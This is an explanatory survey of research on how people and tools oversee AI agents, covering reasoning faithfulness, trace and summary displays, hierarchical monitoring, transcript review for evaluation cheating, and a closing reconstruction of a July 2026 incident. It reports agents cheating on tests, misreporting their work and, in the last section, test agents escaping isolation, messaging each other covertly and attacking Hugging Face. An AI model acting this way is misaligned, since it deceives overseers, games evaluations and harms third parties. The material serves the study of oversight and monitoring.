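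An oracle's "yes" can also be wrong. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) tested four oracles on models fine-tuned to hold a secret word that never appeared in their output. The oracles' numerical ratings of their own confidence were useless. For free-text answers, the best measure of confidence was how often an oracle's answers agreed when it was asked 20 times. If an auditor could list the possible words in advance, having the oracle score each one worked even better.

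Common words also cause false alarms. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) generates text from the differences between fine-tuned models and their originals. For one base model, the word "book" appeared in 40% of the texts about models whose target word was something else. An auditor needs to know this rate before treating a mention of books as a discovery.

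### Why stated reasons are still worth reading

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that nobody should treat a chain of thought as a sufficient explanation without further checks, but they recommend continuing to use it for communication and monitoring. One good reason to do so is that anyone can read a chain of thought, and a program can search thousands of them, while an attribution graph requires access to the model and a trained researcher.

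A chain of thought is most useful when it reveals a problem that the answer alone would not, as when a model writes that the grader expects C and that it will therefore answer C. Young's main method found such acknowledgements in 78% of the cases where a grader hint had changed the answer. But a chain of thought that mentions no hint is weak evidence that there was no influence, especially if training rewarded the model for exploiting hints. Young reports that in Chen and colleagues' experiments, models trained this way mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

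Changing the written reasoning is also a fairly easy way to test whether an answer depends on it. Lanham and colleagues, whose work Young describes, cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, then had the model continue to an answer. If a mistake in the third step changes the answer, the model was using that step. The effect varied considerably between tasks, so a company would need to run the test on its own kind of work.

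*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines cases in which models were instructed to stay faithful to a source but changed its content. With sources that the study classes as opposing, 65% of Claude Sonnet's reasoning texts argued for overriding the source, typically by calling it misinformation. A reader who knew about the instruction could see from this reasoning why the output differed from the source, but to anyone else it would look like responsible caution. GPT-4o's reasoning usually discussed the document's structure and gave no sign that the model would change anything, so a reader could find the change only by comparing the output with the source.

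A writer can avoid part of the problem by introducing a stated reason with "the agent wrote that". Without those words, the sentence becomes a claim about the model's computation, which someone would have to test.

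## How well people check a computer-use agent from its trace or summary

A faithful account of an agent's run can still fail, because its reader may skim it, trust it and miss the agent's mistake. Computer-use agents, which click and type on websites, are useful for studying this problem because their answers are often easy to mark right or wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that can operate a browser, run code and handle files.

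### What people missed in the full trace

Magentic-UI lists the steps of its plan, with a line of text for each action and a summary of each group of actions. Screenshots appear next to the list, and clicking an action opens the matching one. A final summary gives the answer.

In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company gave the agent three jobs at the same time. They could edit its plan, take over the browser and try again. Even so, one of the nine completed pizza orders was wrong, as were five of the ten completed lists of tuna appetizers. The hardest job was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of the twelve completed answers were wrong.

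Small gaps in the agent's work caused many of these errors:

| What the agent did | What the user needed to know |
|---|---|
| Estimated the aquarium's youth price after failing to find it | The price is a guess |
| Assumed the family lived outside Washington State | Residents pay a different price |
| Never scrolled to the recipe site's appetizer section | The list may be incomplete |
| Reported adding three items to a cart that contained two | The report doesn't match the cart |

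The agent estimated the youth price in six runs. Three of the six users noticed, but none of them found the right answer. Only two people noticed the assumption about residence, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching.

Some questions had no single right answer. The aquarium's prices varied by day, and the three people who noticed wanted different calculations, such as an average or a weekend price. In such cases an agent has to tell the user which price it chose, because being more accurate can't settle which one to use.

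Participants found the trace long and repetitive. Several doubted the agent's work but decided not to check it. One saw that the agent was not using the official website but trusted the result anyway.

### Three shorter displays

For the second study, the researchers replaced the long trace with three shorter displays:

- *Flowchart* has boxes for the main actions and arrows for their order.
- *Citation* is a short paragraph that explains the answer, with underlined phrases that open screenshots.
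- *Specification* is a checklist of what the answer must satisfy, followed by the agent's assumptions.

For the train booking, a Specification might show "arrives by 11:00" and "costs at most £60" as ticked and "booking confirmed" as unticked, and list the assumption that the traveller wants a standard ticket.

Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used each display to judge three finished runs, two of which had wrong answers. They could still open the full trace.

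| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 391 s |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 390 s |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 525 s |

People using Specification did best but took longest, and they opened the full trace most often (eight times, compared with four for Flowchart and two for Citation). The extra time may explain part of their advantage.

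The tasks may explain another part, because each display was shown with different tasks. One of the wrong answers shown with Specification was that no gym within 200 metres of a Manhattan park offered early classes, which many people would doubt whatever the display. The scoring also favoured Citation slightly. Participants could answer "insufficient information", and the researchers accepted this as correct for both wrong answers shown with Citation, but for only one of the two shown with each of the other displays.

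The participants' comments are more informative than the scores. Six people said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A Flowchart encourages this judgement because it shows that the agent visited a sensible website but not whether it read the page correctly. But some people found Specification hard to follow because it separated the facts from the order of events.

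### More guidance, more confidence

The final display combined these ideas, keeping the full trace and adding highlights, a short summary, and lists of requirements and assumptions with links to the evidence. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it.

Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with the ordinary trace and four with the new display. Half the agent's answers were wrong. With the new display, participants' overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, their average time fell from 233 to 221 seconds, and their confidence rose from 4.17 to 4.60 on a seven-point scale.

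Working back from the published figures gives the number of cases behind each average:

| Agent's answer | Participant's verdict | Confidence with ordinary trace | Confidence with new display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepted | 5.05 (22 cases) | 4.71 (24 cases) |
| Right | Rejected | 1.50 (2 cases) | None |
| Wrong | Accepted | 3.64 (11 cases) | 4.82 (11 cases) |
| Wrong | Rejected | 3.54 (13 cases) | 4.23 (13 cases) |

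People caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. They were slightly more accurate with the new display only because they accepted two more right answers. They also caught errors faster with it, in 230 seconds instead of 271.

With the ordinary trace, people were much less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so their doubts were a useful warning. That difference disappeared with the new display, so how sure people felt would no longer have helped them decide whether to double-check.

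These are small numbers, and the result could easily change in a larger study. The increase in confidence about wrongly accepted answers was 0.85 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 1.88), the only comparison in the study whose interval excluded zero. The interval for the time saved in catching errors ran from a large saving to a slight loss.

The green ticks may be one cause. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand but based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a tick. In the train example, "booking confirmed" could get a green tick because the agent had told the traveller that the train was booked. A checklist built this way repeats the errors in the agent's account and makes them look more official.

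Participants also tended to check the easy parts, such as arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere. One said they could verify individual facts but not whether the agent's search was complete.

### Evidence that users can click on

Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, argue that logs, summaries and links all make checking a reading task. A link may open a website's default page, without the filters and search terms the agent used. Their system, HANSEL, instead opens the pages behind an answer in the state in which the agent used them. It does this in four steps:

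1. Ordinary code rewrites the log as a series of steps. Each step contains what the agent saw, its written reasoning, its action and the page address.
2. The code groups consecutive steps at the same address into a page.
3. A language model, GPT-5.4, receives the question, the answer and the pages. It selects the pages the agent relied on and the text or settings that matter on each.
4. HANSEL opens these pages in a live browser, repeats the agent's typing, clicking and scrolling, and highlights the evidence in red.

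Users can view the pages side by side or one at a time with a timeline. In one example, a user asks for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, but the agent searches in Highland Park. The user can see the mistake in the highlighted location, change the location on the page, and get new results with the student filter and price order still in place.

In 96 agent runs labelled by hand, only 25% of the steps contained evidence for the answer. The rest were mostly navigation, failed attempts and abandoned searches. HANSEL found 86% of the pages with evidence, and 80% of the pages it selected were correct. It also highlighted some text that was not on the page, because the model had treated reasoning as page content.

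The model is instructed to leave out abandoned plans and pages that failed to load. This shortens the display considerably, but a failed page can be the reason an answer has no support, as in the Halden Bridge run. HANSEL can still reveal some gaps. For example, if an agent answers from memory, there may be no evidence pages to show, which should make a user suspicious.

If a price has changed since the run, a user checking the live page sees the new price. That may suit a shopper, but an auditor needs a copy of what the agent saw.

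In the user study, 14 people each completed eight tasks, four with HANSEL and four with an ordinary answer and source links. They had access to the full list of the agent's actions in both conditions. They had to submit the right answer, so when the agent's answer was wrong, they had to notice the error and correct it.

| | Source links | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct submissions when the agent was right | 25 of 28 | 27 of 28 |
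| Correct submissions when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
| Average time for correct submissions | 168 s | 130 s |
| Effort for correct submissions (1–7) | 4.39 | 2.89 |
| Confidence (1–7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The differences in time, effort and confidence were statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was not. Screen recordings help explain the time saved. With source links, people often repeated the agent's searches in their own browser. They finished only 2 of 42 correct submissions without leaving the interface, versus 23 of 46 with HANSEL.

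Repeating a search is slow, but it provides an independent check. Zhang and colleagues report that some HANSEL users accepted the answer after checking that the agent had taken the expected actions, without examining whether those actions were correct. The researchers were present throughout and had asked for correct answers, so people may check even less in everyday use.

### What developers read and skip

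In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about how they oversee coding agents at work. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the developers worked at the researchers' own company, so the habits they described may not be typical of other companies or later periods.

How much the developers read depended on the job. One who worked on a large shared system said he read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on him to know how the code worked. For prototypes, several let the agent work almost unsupervised. Reading everything is especially tedious because the agent can change other parts of the code when asked to fix one problem, so the developer has to review it all again.

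Most skipped the agent's reasoning and rarely watched it work. They used four shortcuts when reviewing the result:

- They read the plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed summaries, file lists or function names for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when the programming language or library was new to them.

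The first two shortcuts look risky because coding agents often abandon planned steps, and code can pass its tests and still have faults. Trusting an agent in unfamiliar areas is understandable, but it means people do the least checking where mistakes are hardest for them to spot.

Skimming can work if the right facts are easy to see. One developer compared the agent's closing summary with its reasoning and the changes it had made. Checking the summary against the changes is useful, but agreement between the summary and the reasoning is weaker evidence because the agent wrote both.

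Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to agents that produce more work than anyone can review. Anyone writing an account for developers should therefore assume they will read it quickly, and put an untested change or an abandoned step where they will see it.

### Are short summaries the problem?

The main argument for short summaries is that they save time. In the study of the three displays, participants expected doing a task themselves to take seven to eight minutes on average. Checking the agent's answer took them six and a half to nearly nine minutes, though this included thinking aloud and writing down their reasons. If checking takes as long as doing the work, there is little point in delegating it. Long traces don't guarantee careful checking either, since people choose what to skip.

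The objection is that a short account of a sensible process gives people a reason to stop checking. "The agent searched for student apartments and sorted them by price" accurately describes the Detroit run but leaves out the mistake. A participant in the final Magentic-UI study said they could "shut [their] brain off when using these systems".

That risk is real, but these experiments don't show that short displays cause it. Confidence rose with the final Magentic-UI display, which contained more text than the ordinary trace, and with HANSEL, whose users could still open the full list of actions. Among the three short displays, people caught the most errors with the one that listed requirements and assumptions. More detail alone doesn't solve the problem, because people also missed errors in the full trace. Better links saved time, but in these two studies they improved accuracy slightly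 at most.

A more likely cause is that highlights and ticks make an agent's work look already checked. This is a guess, because none of the studies presented the same facts at different lengths. Zhang and colleagues suggest prompting users to inspect specific evidence before they accept an answer, but did not test this.

For now, it seems reasonable to cut routine steps from a summary and keep anything the agent guessed, failed to find or didn't check. Participants similarly wanted to see the other options the agent could have chosen, and to know whether it had found evidence against a requirement or no evidence at all.

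### Can a model find the choices that matter?

Somebody has to identify those guesses and missing checks before a summary can include them, and the Magentic-UI researchers did this by hand. An agent may not record that it made a choice, especially when it accepts a website's default. Magentic-UI consistently assumed that visitors to the Seattle Children's Museum were Washington residents and that visitors to the aquarium were not. The museum's website listed all its prices on one page, while the aquarium's required residents to tick a box.

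*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can find decisions that an agent made in a software project without telling the user. Its benchmark, AgentMonBench, covers decisions that affect a task's goals, its constraints or the meaning of its results. Reasonable decisions count too. For example, dropping incomplete records from a dataset may be sensible, but it changes which people the results describe.

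The benchmark has three parts, each with 100 examples:

- *SpecGAP* removes requirements from a project's written instructions but leaves the code that implements them. The model has to find behaviour that the instructions no longer specify, such as how to score unanswered questions.
- *SilentSwap* makes five changes to a project's code so that it contradicts the instructions but still passes the existing tests. One change might count answers with a similar meaning as correct when the instructions require an exact match.
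- *FeedbackTrace* uses real sessions from SWE-chat, cut off just before the user objects to something the agent did. The model has to identify the decision that prompted the objection, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up.

Models drafted much of the reference material, and people reviewed it. For FeedbackTrace, reviewers rewrote the description of the decision in all 100 sessions and changed the supporting evidence in 36. Two reviewers working independently agreed on 93 sessions.

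The researchers tested eight models, first on the original material and then with an *Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph*. Ordinary code builds this graph by grouping each request with the resulting actions and responses, then linking related groups. In LEDGER, a language model draws the links instead. The table gives the range across the models, and its first two rows are scores from 0 to 1.

| Test | Original material | With the graph |
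|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP: identifying missing requirements | 0.12–0.49 | 0.22–0.56 |
| SilentSwap: explaining what changed | 0.13–0.69 | 0.16–0.73 |
| FeedbackTrace: sessions with at least one correct evidence pointer | 34–55% | 37–61% |

Even with the graph, the best models cited none of the correct evidence in 39% of the real sessions. Results were worse for longer sessions, where readers need the most help. Without the graph, three of the models averaged 67% on the shortest third of sessions and 42% on the longest third. These figures may understate what the models can do, because at least six of the eight ran with their reasoning mode off.

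With the graph, GPT-5.6 Terra cited correct evidence in 58% of sessions, up from 54% without it, but it did not describe the decisions any better.

FeedbackTrace includes only decisions that a user noticed and objected to, so it would not include a default that nobody questioned, like the aquarium's non-resident price. The other two parts can include unnoticed choices, but the researchers created those gaps and changes artificially.

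Sun and colleagues also added the graph to OpenAI's coding agent Codex and tried it on five research tasks. In one, a check of a connection to an outside service had passed by using a saved response instead of contacting the service. Codex alone did not mention this, but with the added review it told the user that the live connection remained unverified. Five tasks is a small sample, and the researchers did not measure whether such warnings helped people make better decisions.

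Warnings also take time to read. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies already found the amount to check overwhelming, and one suggested ordering the assumptions by importance. AgentMonBench's reference answers similarly distinguish choices that an agent must disclose from those merely worth disclosing. If a summary listed every default setting, readers would probably miss the one that changed the family's aquarium price.

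## Summarising thousands of agent runs

Organisations that run agents at scale collect far more traces than anyone can read. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a 2025 study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), covers 6,390 attempts by nine models at hacking puzzles. Many of the transcripts are over 10,000 words long. At 250 words a minute, one person working full-time would need about four months to read a thousand transcripts of that length. Anyone summarising such a collection has to choose which runs to show, as well as which events from each run.

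### Anthropic's summaries of summaries

In October 2024, Anthropic gave Claude the ability to operate computers. The usual safeguard against misuse is a classifier that scores each interaction for harm. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (2025), Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues argue that this was not enough, because developers train classifiers on harms they already know about, and a score for one interaction can't reveal harm that appears only across many. For example, a request to click a button on a website could come from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks.

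Their method has four steps:

1. A language model summarises each interaction. Up to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images become a few hundred, covering the user's intent, any real-world outcomes and details such as the language used.
2. A model receives hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, and writes a *usage summary*. This breaks down what the user does, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions.
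3. The model also assigns a level of harm. Its prompt gives examples for each level but tells it to flag other obvious harm too.
4. Anthropic's staff read the flagged usage summaries. If a summary seems to show a violation, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

The open-ended instruction in step 3 proved useful. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the prompt had not mentioned.

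Suppose an account has Claude carry out 20 short sessions in one afternoon. Three of the session summaries read:

> Session 3: At the user's request, Claude opened a recipe blog, clicked an advert for saucepans and stayed on the shop's page for 40 seconds.
>
> Session 11: At the user's request, Claude opened a fishing blog, clicked an advert for a travel agent and stayed on its page for 35 seconds.
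>
> Session 17: At the user's request, Claude opened a gardening blog, clicked an advert for car insurance and stayed on the insurer's page for 45 seconds.

A classifier might give each session a 2% probability of fraud, and the average for the account would still be 2%. The usage summary could read:

> In all 20 sessions, the user had Claude click one advert on a small blog and leave the advertiser's page within a minute. The blogs cover unrelated subjects. No session contains a test result or a fault report. This may be click fraud (see sessions 3, 11 and 17).

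An agency checking that its clients' adverts work might produce similar sessions, so a person still has to investigate. The pattern is visible only because each session summary mentioned the advert and the short stay. If the summaries had all said "Claude visited a website and clicked a link", the usage summary would probably have described ordinary browsing.

### How well the method works

Anthropic's staff compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries of interactions with the originals. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough to assess harm and 98% complete enough. These are good results, but at those rates an account with 300 interactions would have about 12 summaries that were not accurate enough and about six not complete enough. Those could easily be the summaries of the unusual interactions.

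Sumers and colleagues found usage summaries harder to evaluate. They call the summaries highly reliable but give no figures. Their reviewers read the usage summary first, and read the underlying interactions only if the summary looked suspicious. This procedure can expose false alarms, but it is poor at finding harmful accounts whose summaries look innocent.

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) independently tested a similar method in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*. They used language models to monitor agents carrying out harmful tasks, such as disabling a firewall. The monitors' average accuracy was 77%, and hierarchical summarisation improved it by up to 13%, but the researchers still considered monitoring unreliable. Each of their tasks was harmful by itself, so the test doesn't show how well usage summaries detect click farms.

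Anthropic seems to have kept and extended the method. Sumers and colleagues were already adapting it to watch for dangerous uses in hacking and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. C# Corner's August 2025 overview, *Safeguarding Claude*, still lists it among Anthropic's monitoring methods, alongside a system that looks for patterns across many users. Anthropic reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans on appeal. Those figures combine all its detection methods, so they are little help in judging this one.

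### How a rare event disappears

Suppose another account uses Claude for a small firm's bookkeeping, in 300 sessions. In one of the 90 steps of session 214, Claude attaches the wrong file to an email:

| Record | Text |
|---|---|
| Log, step 61 | Email to a tile supplier, attachment `payroll_september.xlsx`, sent |
| Session summary | Claude matched 84 invoices to payments, corrected three entries and emailed documents to suppliers. All tasks succeeded. |
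| Usage summary | The account does routine bookkeeping for a small firm. No harmful use found. |

The session summary contains no false statement about the email, but it leaves out the file name, which is the one detail that matters. The model that writes the usage summary never receives the file name, so it can't detect the mistake. As with the robot's history tree, the full record still exists, but nobody has a reason to open it. A check of ten random sessions would have a one in 30 chance of including session 214.

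Some prompts exclude such details on purpose. *Hodoscope* (2026), a system for finding misbehaviour by AI agents, reduces each action to two lines of about ten words, one for the action and one for its apparent motive. Its prompt tells the model to report failures, but also to use generic phrases and not to summarise the content of successful output. This is meant to give the same action in two different projects nearly the same summary, so that actions are easy to compare. But the payroll email might become "Sent an email with a spreadsheet attached" and "For sharing financial documents with a supplier", which could also describe dozens of harmless emails. The second line would also present a guess about Claude's motive as a fact.

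Research on other kinds of text has found similar losses. According to *Scaling Multi-Document Event Summarization* (2025), summaries of summaries become more abstract at each level and often omit names and numbers. The best intermediate summaries contained significantly more of the important information than the final ones.

Summaries sometimes keep rare facts, however. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' summaries consistently mentioned adverse effects, even though only 26% of the documents in one collection covered them. More technical details, such as study design, appeared mainly in summaries of at least 100 words. A model would therefore probably keep an event that looks serious, such as a deleted database, but could more easily omit the payroll email because it looks like ordinary work.

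One remedy is to check each summary for omissions. *ReadingMachine* (2026), a method for summarising large collections of documents, lists omitted points as "orphans" so that they can be added back. The number of orphans stayed high and tended to rise over repeated passes, partly because the program rewrites its summaries from scratch each time. A simpler protection for agent logs would be ordinary code that copies certain facts, such as attachment names and outside email addresses, directly into the usage report.

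### Docent and its analysis plans

Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, starts with a question about a collection of runs. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced it in March 2025, and Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) added a way to write the whole investigation down as a program. Its documentation, Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, describes two kinds of step. A *query* selects, groups or counts runs using recorded facts such as the model or score. A *reading* has a language model examine whatever the query returns, with a separate call for each row. An investigation of agents' mistakes could look like this:

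| Step | Kind | What happens | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Query | Select 100 transcripts | 0 |
| 2 | Reading | Describe any mistakes in each transcript, in one or two sentences | 100 |
| 3 | Query | Put the 100 descriptions into a single row | 0 |
| 4 | Reading | Group the mistakes by cause | 1 |

The user can then divide each group further until the categories are specific enough to act on. A coding agent writes the plan, but people can inspect it and choose to approve each reading before it runs.

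Details can still get lost between steps 2 and 4, as in Anthropic's system, but the reader can see what the model received and what it had to look for. Docent's final report cites the runs behind each claim, but Transluce warns that a step can cite only material passed directly into it. If step 4 receives only the descriptions, it can't cite the original transcripts, so someone checking a claim that 30 agents failed because of a missing program would have to trace it back through step 2.

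One of Docent's early findings was that agents on InterCode, a benchmark used to assess hacking ability, were trying to use software packages that were not installed. Transluce reports that adding the packages raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%. The original score had therefore understated what the model could do. Because the team reran the test after adding the packages, the improvement is good evidence that the missing packages caused many of the failures.

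GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower than GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. In an account reproduced on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, Transluce attributes the drop to time-outs, which affected 49% of the newer model's runs and 29% of the older one's. This is plausible given those rates, but some of the runs that timed out might have failed anyway. Rerunning them with more time would show whether time-outs caused the drop.

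### How US evaluators looked for cheating

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used transcript analysis to check its own tests. It wanted to know whether agents had passed by cheating, such as by looking up the answer. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. Three language models each receive the transcript, the test score, the intended solution, and a list of known kinds of cheating with an "other" category.
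2. Each model reports any cheating, with a reason, the relevant message numbers and a confidence rating from 1 to 10.
3. The program averages the ratings and keeps cases that score at least 5.
4. People check the cases in which cheating seems to have succeeded.

CAISI found the following cases:

| Test | What the agents did | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) | Found solutions online | 3 by GPT-5, 1 by o3 |
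| SWE-bench Verified (498 software problems) | Read a newer version of the code that contained the fix | 2 by o3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests without properly fixing the problem | 5 by o4-mini |
| CVE-Bench (15 tasks with known security flaws) | Produced the required effect without using the flaw | Several tasks, at least five models |

In one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o was supposed to use a specific flaw to put a server into an infinite loop. Instead, it sent the server endless random data, which also made the server stop responding.

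Spot checks could easily miss such cases. Someone who read a random 20 of o4-mini's 498 transcripts would have an 81% chance of seeing none of the five. Asking the agents would not solve the problem either. In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with reviewing models that flag too much, such as every internet search, and then refining the rules through human checks. The models also needed information that was missing from the transcripts. They struggled to tell whether an agent had succeeded, and they became much better at recognising unintended solutions once CAISI gave them the intended ones. CAISI has since decided to run its coding tests offline. It also changed the CVE-Bench instructions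 to say that using an attack other than the intended one counts as failure.

People had checked the successful cases in CAISI's results, but the tool may have missed others. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) is a guide by staff from AISI, CAISI and other organisations. It recommends checking some of the transcripts that a program did not flag, in case the program missed relevant ones. In the guide's example, a search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" missed agents that refused a task in other words. Models can also report things that aren't in the transcript, so the guide advises making them cite the relevant passage.

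Even perfect transcript analysis can't find every fault in a test. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) gives the example of a test that an agent could pass by listing every possible answer. Transcripts can reveal the flaw if an agent tries this, but otherwise someone has to examine the test itself.

### Choosing the moments that matter

Researchers faced a similar selection problem with game-playing agents before language models became common. Watching hours of play is tedious, and most moments reveal little. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, wrote a program that picks short clips from situations where the agent's choice matters most. It measures the importance of a situation *s* like this:

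```
importance of s = highest value of any action in s − lowest value of any action in s
```

The value of an action is the agent's own estimate of the future reward if it takes that action. In Pac-Man, where the player eats dots and avoids ghosts, the estimates might be:

| Situation | Left | Right | Up | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost close by on the right | 900 | 200 | 850 | 900 − 200 = 700 |
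| Empty corridor | 640 | 620 | Not possible | 640 − 620 = 20 |

The program would therefore choose a clip of the ghost. In the experiments, it ran 50 games and kept five clips, each 40 moves long so that viewers could see the context.

To test the clips, Amir and Amir trained three Pac-Man agents to different levels of skill. Forty people watched clips of two agents at a time and chose one to play on their behalf, with a bonus for picking the better player. The odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips. If people chose correctly 60% of the time with random clips, that would mean about 78% with HIGHLIGHTS. The odds were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play. Those early clips could be misleading because the best agent seemed to take more risks then.

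People's confidence did not always match their accuracy. When they compared the middle and best agents, they chose correctly more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but they were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people can't allow for information they don't know is missing.

The most important moments can also be nearly identical, such as five narrow escapes from a ghost. A second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new moment with the most similar one already selected and keeps the more important of the two. In an experiment with 48 people, the odds of a correct choice for the hardest pair of agents were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with the original program. There was no significant difference for the other two pairs.

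The formula has a serious weakness because it relies on the agent's own estimates. If a badly trained agent estimates that running into the ghost will earn 880 points, the importance of that situation falls from 700 to 50. The program may then leave out the moment that shows the agent underestimates the danger. The formula also works poorly when an agent has many possible actions. A coding agent could delete the whole project at almost any step, so almost every step would be rated important. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that important situations don't necessarily show what an agent is trying to achieve.

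### Importance, frequency or the reader's question

The rule for choosing runs and moments largely determines which mistakes a summary will contain:

| Select by | Good for | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | Showing how an agent acts when much is at stake | Makes dramatic events seem common, and misses harm built from trivial actions |
| Frequency | Describing typical behaviour | Misses rare but serious events |
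| The reader's question | Finding a known kind of problem | Misses problems nobody thought to ask about |

Selecting by importance would probably include the payroll email from the bookkeeping account if the program treated every outgoing attachment as a risk. It would be less likely to catch the click farm, where no single click matters. Selecting by frequency would probably catch the click farm, because repeated clicks are the most common activity in that account, but miss the email, which happened once in 300 sessions. Averages also hide rare events. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) warns that averages create false confidence and recommends also tracking how much results vary within each category.

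A model asked "Did any personal data leave the firm?" would find the payroll email if it read the original sessions and not their summaries. *Transect* (2026) uses this approach for long test runs. The user defines the categories of interest, and language models label the transcript with links back to the source. Someone who defined categories only for accounting errors would still miss the email. CAISI's "other" category and Anthropic's instruction to flag unlisted harms reduce this risk, but they depend on a model recognising the problem.

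Readers also need to know how common the examples are, whichever rule selects them. Amir and Amir recommend telling viewers how likely each situation is, so that they don't give one event too much or too little weight. In the bookkeeping account, the writer could state that Claude sent payroll data to a supplier in one of 300 sessions, and how many of the 300 anyone had checked for similar emails.

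## Reconstructing the July 2026 Hugging Face incident from agent records

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use a given security flaw to break into a program. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other and the internet. But many of the tasks were impossible, and about 1,200 agents, looking for another way to pass, began leaving messages for each other on a shared internal service. Some reached the internet, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They copied credentials, private code and some private data before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

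The agents left far more text than anyone could read, so each account of the incident depends heavily on which records its authors had and how they cut them down.

### Three accounts of one attack

Hugging Face published its technical timeline first, on 27 July, according to the security company Elastic. The summary quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* gives a total of about 17,600 recovered actions, in about 6,280 clusters. Hugging Face's staff had first tried to analyse the attack with an American commercial model, but its safety filters interfered. The company complained that such filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", The Stack reported. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese lab Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers.

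OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published an independent investigation the same day. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the investigators learned in six days at OpenAI's offices.

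| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Victim | Developer and operator of the agents | Outside researchers, unpaid |
| Main sources | Actions recovered from the attacker's logs on a code sandbox | Its own system logs and records of training and test runs, with help from outside advisers | Over 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning |
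| Purpose | To establish what the attacker did and reached | To explain why safeguards failed and prevent a repeat | To find out how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together |
| Likely readers | Customers and security teams | The AI industry and security teams | AI safety researchers and the public |
| Period | 9–13 July | April to July | Mostly 7–13 July |

The accounts differ even on whether the attacker was one agent or many. Hugging Face's summary describes "an autonomous AI agent", probably because hundreds of agents using the same tools and stolen credentials look like one from the outside. Wijk and colleagues could tell them apart because they had the agents' messages and reasoning.

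Only OpenAI's report covers how the company handled the earlier warnings. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were already using the internal service as a message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, but it also states that the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the attack. Wijk and colleagues think one of those safeguards would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but their agreement with OpenAI did not cover testing this.

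The accounts also differ on smaller details. On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face credentials exposed online. Wijk and colleagues mention two working ones, whereas OpenAI counts 14, and neither explains the difference.

### Finding out how much of the record was missing

OpenAI copied the part of the service used as the main message board, which contained about 20 million files and directories. The agents began their messages with "zz", and filtering for that prefix left about 1.2 million entries. Most of those were fragments of files, because agents had to split anything long into hundreds or thousands of pieces. After reassembling the fragments, Wijk and colleagues had about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages.

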